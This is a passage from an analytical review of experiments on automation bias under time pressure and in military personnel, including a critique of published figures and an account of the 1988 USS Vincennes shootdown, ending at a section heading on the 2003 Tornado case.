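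The rival prediction is that people under pressure fall back on habit. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, cite older research in which hurried people stuck to one way of solving a problem even when a better one existed. An operator who normally works by hand may therefore ignore the aid when hurried, especially if using it takes extra steps. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that people with little attention to spare decide by intuition. That fits either prediction, because someone's intuition may be to trust the aid or to distrust it.

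Anchoring could produce both results. People who answer before seeing the advice anchor on their own answer, and time pressure leaves them less time to move away from it.

### What to count

Time pressure can change how often people follow advice, how often they follow wrong advice and how accurate they are overall, and these need not move together. Take the hurried operator from the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the same operator is right 80% of the time when calm, answers before seeing the advice and always switches when the two differ. These are the results for 100 decisions, again with independent errors:

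| | Calm | Hurried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before seeing the advice | 80 | 60 |
| Switches to the aid's answer | 26 | 42 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 18 | 36 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Final answers that match wrong advice | 10 | 10 |
| Right in the end | 90 | 90 |

The operator treats the aid the same way in both columns. Time pressure still raises the number of switches by more than half, because the operator makes more mistakes for the aid to correct. It also lowers the number of right answers the operator gives up, because the operator starts with fewer of them. A researcher who counted all switches would therefore report more reliance under pressure, while one who counted only switches from right to wrong would report less automation bias.

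How much a crew should rely on an aid also depends on the time available. An aid that is right 70% of the time is less accurate than this operator is when calm, but more accurate than the operator is when hurried. So a crew that overrides the aid in quiet periods and follows it during a raid could be well calibrated.

### When the advice comes first

Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest rise in people accepting wrong advice under time pressure. They asked 316 people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, using a set of logical rules for each one. An AI aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason with its recommendations. Some participants worked without timers. Others saw a countdown for the whole session and another that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, though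 they could continue after the puzzle countdown reached zero.

Among people who saw the advice before answering, those without timers gave the same answer as the aid in 41% of the cases where it was wrong or second best, and those with timers did so in 59%. People with timers took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76, but their accuracy score, which gave half credit for a second-best medicine, was only slightly lower, at 74% instead of 77%. People with no aid scored 66% without timers and 51% with them. The aid therefore raised scores by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them, even though people with timers accepted more of its errors.

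The rise from 41% to 59% probably overstates the effect of the advice. Hurried people without an aid also made more mistakes, and some of those mistakes would have matched the aid's bad recommendations by coincidence. A fairer measure would subtract these coincidental matches.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes. Agreement with bad advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. Participants who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, which made the untimed periods a less reliable comparison. If military crews behave the same way, habits from fast drills could carry over to decisions for which they have plenty of time.

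Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, used a task closer to command. Participants chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and caught fewer of its errors. When the display showed more of the aid's reasoning, participants used the advice more accurately, but time pressure impaired their performance just as much.

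The evidence from searching images is less consistent. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which hurried participants followed a diagnostic aid more. This helped them because the aid was highly reliable. Participants with enough time overrode it too often and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried participants did at least as well as the aid. In a simulated drone search for targets, relying more on an aid under time pressure improved performance when the aid was reliable and worsened it when it was unreliable.

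*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found that people under more time pressure did not depend more on an aid. One group had 5 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage and the other had 10. Half the time, participants had an aid that was right in 85% of cases. They had to uncover each image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it they had inspected.

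Two papers cite a related luggage experiment by Rieger and Manzey for opposite findings. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it as a case of people agreeing with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, cite it for reduced reliance when time is short. The experiment's main results concern overall performance, so they cannot show whether time pressure made people follow wrong advice more often. When participants saw the advice before searching, having 4.5 seconds instead of 9 worsened their performance with or without the aid. When they searched first and then saw the advice, the shorter time worsened performance only for those working without the aid.

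### When people answer first

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants judged for themselves whether the two photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer, with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

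| Time to look at the faces | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before seeing the advice | 67.6% | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Changed their answer | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |

Participants with less time to look changed their answers more often and gained more from the system. At least part of the increase happened because they had more mistakes to correct, as in the invented example. They still used the system badly at every speed, scoring below the 92.3% they would have reached by accepting all its verdicts.

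The system gave each participant two wrong verdicts at each speed. These led participants to abandon right answers, and the loss was not significantly larger when they had less time. But hurried participants had fewer right answers to lose. The loss was 31% of their initial right answers after a 10-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 44% after 2. That looks like an effect of time pressure, though there were too few wrong verdicts to be sure.

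The results of Hua and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Swaroop and colleagues partly because the two studies counted differently. Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched wrong advice, whether or not the advice had caused it. By that count, the participants of Hua and colleagues also followed wrong advice more often after a shorter look, partly because more of them were already wrong before the advice.

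Whether participants switched to the system's verdict depended much more on their confidence than on whether the verdict was right. When they had called their own answer a guess, they switched 30% of the time if the system was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they had called their answer definite, they switched 6.7% of the time whether the system was right or wrong. The faces were no longer visible when they decided whether to switch, so they could check the advice only against memory.

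Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. Genetic tests need samples with a minimum share of tumour cells, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. They recorded automation bias when a participant's first estimate was on the right side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

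This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both. In those cases, the final estimate was on average 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence that it becomes more severe is weak, because the errors varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance among so few cases.

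The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the AI in general is stronger. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), average reliance across all images rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. The countdown hardly changed average error when people had the AI (11.7 to 12.2 points), but error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they didn't.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it cannot be compared directly with the 59% of bad recommendations that hurried people accepted in the alien puzzles. It may also include changes that the AI did not cause. When someone judges the same image again after two weeks, their estimate can cross the threshold without the AI's help, and the experiment had no second round without the AI to show how often that happens. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth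 on average, but it did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, where 38 estimates that agreed with it went from right to wrong and 29 went from wrong to right.

Both experiments shortened the time people had to examine the evidence. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguished this from the time people had to reconsider after receiving the AI's advice. Shortening the initial examination did not consistently make people rely on the AI more, and the effect depended on the task. People usually followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider.

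Anchoring predicts this result and also fits the results of the alien puzzles. People who had to give their own answer before seeing the advice agreed with bad recommendations 36% of the time without timers and 44% with them, a much smaller difference than when the advice came first. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found mixed effects of time limits and incentives on whether people took an AI's advice. "Time pressure" may be too broad a term to predict what people will do.

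### Planning and launching strikes

The strike-planning experiment by Boussemart and colleagues used a military task, though most of its participants were students at MIT. Participants matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions by hand or used software to generate a plan. The software's plan always met the fixed rules, such as using the right warhead, but was usually not the best available. Each run lasted five minutes. In one of the two runs, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions, so participants had 90 seconds to plan again.

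Among the 16 people with usable data, the odds of calling on the software were twice as high in the run with new orders (margin of error 1.2 to 3.4 times). Overall performance did not differ significantly. Time pressure may not fully explain the increase, because the new orders also required a second plan. The software never proposed an invalid plan, so the experiment cannot show whether planners under time pressure accept wrong advice.

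The interviews afterwards support both predictions. Several participants said they realised too late that they should have used the software after the change, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as suboptimal. The participant who scored highest in the hurried run considered the software's plan good enough, accepted it and then improved one part of it.

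Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. An AI advised them in half the trials. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. The researchers found no significant effect of time or AI advice on these rates.

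Participants could have over-relied on the AI without changing the attack rate, because the effects of wrong advice to attack and wrong advice to hold fire could cancel out. The paper doesn't report the AI's accuracy or the share of its advice that participants followed. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' sense of responsibility averaged 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. It averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time as support for the idea that pressure leads to over-reliance, but people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without following the AI more than usual.

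### Command simulations at a single speed

Other simulations gave people wrong advice on military decisions but did not compare shorter and longer deadlines, so they can show that people accept such advice but not that time pressure is the reason.

In Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, 64 engineering students chose which in-flight Tomahawk missile to redirect to a new target. They worked from a printed table of missiles and targets while other students timed them. In one of their two trials, symbols in the table showed an algorithm's ranking of three candidate missiles. For half the students, this ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account intelligence that they had.

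Students decided much faster with the ranking, which accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time after adjusting for individual differences. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they chose wrongly more often when the recommendation was wrong. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the students with wrong recommendations also had an extra fact to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. A comparison group with the same intelligence but no ranking would have shown how much of the difference came from the advice. Cummings and Guerlain cautiously left recommendations out of their next prototype, which only listed the missiles that could reach the target.

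Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared these two kinds of support in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Eighteen participants performed a "sensor to shooter" task, deciding which units should engage which targets. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended decisions. When the aid was fairly reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised information. When it was less reliable, errors in both kinds of support reduced accuracy. With so few participants, the result needs repeating, but it matches what Sarter and Schroeder found with pilots dealing with ice.

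Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave each participant 12 trials. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot randomly disagreed with them half of the time.

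| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right in the end when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The images went by quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so a shortage of time to decide cannot explain why they deferred to the robot. They could check the robot only against their own memory, which they did not trust, since their average confidence was only about 55%. They also never learned whether earlier answers had been right. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although it had never demonstrated that it was. If they had been right about the robot, changing their answers would have been sensible.

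Hua and colleagues' figures imply that participants deferred to the system in about half of their disagreements with it, knowing that it was right 92.3% of the time. Participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues deferred more often than that, even though the advice they received was random. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people's doubts about their own answers seem to affect whether they defer at least as much as the aid's record of accuracy does.

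### Why the experiments disagree

This table shows how the results changed when people had less time. A dash marks an outcome for which there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Time available | Advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | No timer, or a suggested 60 s | – | 41% to 59% | Score from 77% to 74% |
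| Same experiment, own answer first | No timer, or a suggested 60 s | – | 36% to 44% | Score from 79% to 76% |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 s or 12 s | – | Rose | Accuracy fell |
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 s or 5 s | No rise | – | – |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 s or 2 s to look | Switches from 14.8% to 17.7% | No significant rise in right answers lost | Accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit, or 10 s | From 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 7% of all estimates in both | Average error from 11.7 to 12.2 points |
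| Boussemart and colleagues | 5 min, or 90 s to replan | Odds of using software doubled | Not tested | No significant change |

The experiments gave mixed results on whether people accept more wrong advice under time pressure. In those that compared people with and without an aid, a good aid usually restored some of the accuracy lost to time pressure. The main exception is the luggage experiment in which the advice came first.

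The aid's reliability does not explain that disagreement. Time pressure increased reliance on an aid that gave the best answer 60% of the time and on others that were right more than 90% of the time, but not on the luggage aid that was right 85% of the time. Reliability mainly determines whether the extra reliance helps. The type of task does not explain the disagreement either, since reliance rose in some visual search experiments but not in others.

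How easily people could check the advice explains more of the difference between the studies. In the alien puzzles, people could catch every error by working through the rules, but this took most of a minute, and the timers discouraged them from doing it. Comparing vehicles for a mission also takes many seconds. These two experiments showed the clearest rise in how often people accepted wrong advice. In the face-matching task, people could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, however long they had looked at first. The pathologists could see the tissue throughout, but they normally make such estimates by a brief visual assessment, so a 10-second limit may have prevented few checks.

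On this account, time pressure does the most harm when people could have caught the error by checking but no longer have time to check. A shorter deadline changes little if they could not have caught the error anyway, or can catch it at a glance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments behind it differ in many other ways, and a proper test would vary the difficulty of checking and the time available in the same experiment. Tatasciore and Loft came close by showing people more of the aid's reasoning, which should have made its errors easier to find. This did not protect people from the effects of the shorter deadline, which is some evidence against the explanation, although reading the reasoning also takes time.

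People seem to consider whether checking advice is worthwhile. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify an aid's advice with a calculator but lost money each time. They verified more often, and rejected more wrong advice, when more money depended on the decision. A missile crew has even stronger reasons to check, but it cannot finish in time if the check takes 20 seconds and it has only 11.

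None of these experiments closely reproduces a real raid, in which the aid is very accurate and lives are at risk. Research on chatbots has also begun to vary time, but *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) concerns critical thinking, not split-second approval of a recommendation. Very accurate aids are also hard to study because they make so few errors. An experiment needs about 290 wrong recommendations at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share that people accept. That requires about 2,900 decisions at each speed if the aid is wrong once in 10 recommendations, and about 290,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000.

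## Are military personnel less prone to automation bias than civilians?

Most participants in the timing experiments were students or members of the public, so the results may not apply to people with military training. In the most direct comparison so far, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, switched to an AI's wrong answer less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. The difference is probably real, but the cadets were also much better at the task, which may explain it just as well as anything the army taught them about AI.

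### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The task comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden.

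After most of these answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. In the other rounds, about one in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer. The survey described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people who know a little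 trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often the AI misled them. The advice was randomly set to be right or wrong, so it was right about half the time, and participants averaged 53% in practice. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored about as well as someone who never did, so there is no basis for calling 25% too much or 20% too little. There were also few people at the upper end of the curve. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 for AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

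Another result from Horowitz and Kahn is better evidence that knowing about AI helps. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

### Two pairs of figures

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured automation bias using only the easier images, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

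In the study, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. The reported probabilities adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI were 8.3% and 18.2%. These are about twice as high mainly because they exclude trials where the advice was right, which made up about half the total.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
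| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of the half with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted probability when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjustment changes very little. The second pair is more useful because it estimates how likely a person is to accept a wrong recommendation when one appears. It also comes from a model that accounts for each person completing several trials, and the difference is still statistically significant.

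These figures understate how often people gave up a right answer. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could change someone's mind only if their first answer was right. If participants were as accurate on these images as on the practice ones, cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, and civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice images were easier, but they suggest the gap between cadets and civilians could be wider than published.

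### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts don't support that conclusion, because most of the trials counted as rejections must be ones in which the AI agreed with the person.

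About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of those trials as aversion. Cadets could reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. For all 229 to be real rejections, at least 89% of the cadets' first answers in the trials with correct advice must have been wrong. Tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time, and the cadets were wrong 23% of the time in practice. The civilian count, 718 of about 796 trials, has the same problem.

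The likely cause is that the researchers counted any failure to switch as a rejection. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and did not switch would then count as averse to algorithms. This would also explain why both groups come out near 45%, because the AI's advice is right in half the trials and most people who receive right advice have no reason to switch.

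Judging by practice scores again, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with right advice, and they switched in about 29. So they kept a wrong answer about half the time, compared with roughly 80% for civilians. If so, cadets were better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. But the estimate is uncertain, because the exact number of trials with right advice is missing and a difference of ten would change the 29 by about a third. It also implies that civilians gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, which is hard to believe. It is safest to conclude that the experiment has not yet measured aversion. Counting only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the person could fix this.

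A cadet who was right 77% of the time should have ignored this AI, which was right half the time. The cadets couldn't know this, since the survey told some of them that the adviser was extensively tested. They switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' distinction as a sign of good calibration. It was a sensible response to the description, but the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

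### Training, or skill at the task?

The cadets scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, and in the face-matching experiment people changed their answers much more often when they were unsure. The cadets may simply have recognised the aircraft and known that the AI was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But a score from five images is a very rough measure of skill. Someone guessing at random would typically score about 22 percentage points above or below 50%, and the civilians' scores varied by about 25 points. Roughly four fifths of the variance in their scores is therefore luck, so adjusting for them removes only a small part of any effect of skill.

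In the larger survey, people who got no practice answers right changed their answer after AI advice just over 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect score. At that rate, the 25-point difference in practice scores would explain only about 2 points of the 9-point gap between civilians, who changed their answer in 23% of rounds, and cadets, who did so in 14%. But if four fifths of the variation in scores is luck, the true effect of skill could be about five times as large, which would account for the whole gap. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the adjustment does not rule out skill as the explanation. Researchers could test whether skill is the reason by letting civilians practise until they scored 77% and then giving them the same advice.

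Other differences between the groups could matter too. The civilians took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for the identification task, but it does not address how readily people believe an algorithm. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The cadets may have learned this caution at West Point or from three years of chatbots making mistakes.

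The cadets all attended one American academy and 72% were men, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The cadets' course director invited them to take part in return for a small course bonus. The 236 who accepted were 45% of those invited, and they may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey.

The cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't appear to explain the result. They scored much higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), which would put them past the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model included the other factors. West Point may still have taught the cadets something protective that the index doesn't measure.

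The experiment also can't show whether cadets cope better with time pressure, because everyone had a deadline in the main rounds and no comparison group received advice without one. It couldn't measure omission errors, such as overlooking an aircraft because the AI gave no alert, since the survey asked for an identification every time.

### Other experiments with military personnel

In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian army, navy and air force for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Their results have a better claim than those of the later study by Kahn and colleagues to be "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population", as Kahn and colleagues describe their own. The Belgian drone experiment also came earlier, though its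 published results do not show how often people followed wrong advice.

The Australian trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier, sometimes carrying a gun and sometimes a camera or phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong and which the trainees could check against the video. The other clips had no labels, for comparison.

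Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions. That is reassuring about automation bias, but there is also no sign that correct labels prevented mistaken shots, which were common. In the sharper clips of one series, the published estimates imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, if the model is a standard logistic one. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

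*Black Box Warfare*, a much larger experiment, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting aid and found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

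Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result counts against the idea that soldiers defer to software because it is software. But a comparison between two sources can't show whether people trust either too much. Suppose 60% of the strikes proposed by each source are justified, and personnel approve 90% of those proposed by officers and 80% of those proposed by software. They would be favoring the officers' proposals while still approving too many strikes from both sources.

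Senior officers also say that their trust in AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, the officers read several descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the number of civilians killed, so that he could estimate how each feature affected trust.

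Officers' trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was subject to international regulation and not fully autonomous. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

This evidence covers only what officers say they would trust. They received no advice, so they could not follow a wrong recommendation. The descriptions also told them how precise the system was and what harm it had done, which an operator has to work out during an engagement. An officer who prefers accurate AI may still fail to notice when it makes a mistake.

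### From cadets to an experienced crew

Kahn and colleagues thought cadets might be more prone to automation bias than civilians, but in their West Point experiment they found that cadets were less prone to it. This is evidence against the worry that military training makes people obey a machine as they would a superior.

The cadets' results are much weaker evidence about air defence crews. The cadets saw ten aircraft and had an adviser that was wrong half the time, whereas an experienced operator may rarely have seen the system fail. If long runs of success make people check less, the cadets avoided automation bias in conditions that made it relatively easy to avoid.

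Experience could also help, because operators who know what airliners normally do in their area have a better basis for doubting a label than cadets with five practice images. But they also need independent evidence to check the label against. The cadets could see the wings and tail for themselves, while a missile crew usually sees only the track.

The people at the console may not be officers. Horowitz and Kahn say that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and later-career officers. They also point out that a military can build over-reliance into its procedures. Even a sceptical operator will follow the system's mistakes if ordered to accept its identifications.

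## What do mistaken air-defence shootdowns show about trust in automation?

Accidents are not controlled experiments, but they show how crews used their systems in combat. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, and another Navy F/A-18 in 2024. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written by Kahn and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the 1988 case as bias against automation and the 2003 cases as bias towards it. The official inquiries support parts of both descriptions.

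### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from Vincennes hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

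Aegis had taped its radar data and many of its operators' actions, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the recorded data with the crew's recollections. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It stayed inside its airway and answered identification queries with the code the airport had assigned.

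The crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor reported a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner never sent that code. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but his separate device for identification queries had not followed it. The device stayed on the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

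The main Aegis system, which links every such reply to a track, never linked the military code to the airliner. But a crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display the senior officers were watching. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the "F-14" label remained on the display.

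The mistake about altitude came later, when the aircraft was less than 15 nautical miles away. An operator began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or might have read out only the range and been misheard as giving altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that expectation.

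Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. Rogers was following the gunboats on the large displays, which could not show altitude. The displays also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, which may have made an aircraft three or four miles from its centre look further off course than it was.

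Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He was also dealing with a jammed gun and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots that threw books and equipment to the floor. The adviser was busy too, but reading an altitude twice takes a few seconds, so lack of time made the mistake more likely but not unavoidable.

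### Did Aegis identify the airliner correctly?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft. The Department of Defense's inquiry confirms the climb but not the civilian identification. The airliner sent a Mode III code, which every type of aircraft can use, and Iranian military aircraft had sent such codes while following commercial airways. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

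The sensors recorded the aircraft's position, speed and rising altitude, and an ambiguous code. People supplied the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14". The captain's adviser didn't look at the correct altitude Aegis held, but the crew didn't overrule a correct identification, because Aegis hadn't made one.

It is uncertain whether that altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had ignored repeated warnings. Fogarty noted that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which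 aircraft they were for.

The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew took the aircraft for an airliner. The captain, who had noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and the absence of fighter radar signals, judged that it was no threat. But the aircraft was not heading for his ship, and he was not in a gunfight. His judgement shows that the data allowed a different conclusion, but it does not show that Rogers's crew would have reached it if their displays had been better organised.

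Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the inquiry blamed the operators. The finished inquiry blamed them less. Fogarty found no negligence and emphasised the crew's stress and expectation of an attack. They had heard warnings of one over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Crist censured the adviser for failing to check the information, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Fogarty and Crowe also held Iran responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

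Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large display and to investigate how the query device could follow the selected track. Both changes would have addressed errors the crew made that day, when the equipment made it easy to misread the situation.

### The Tornado, 2003

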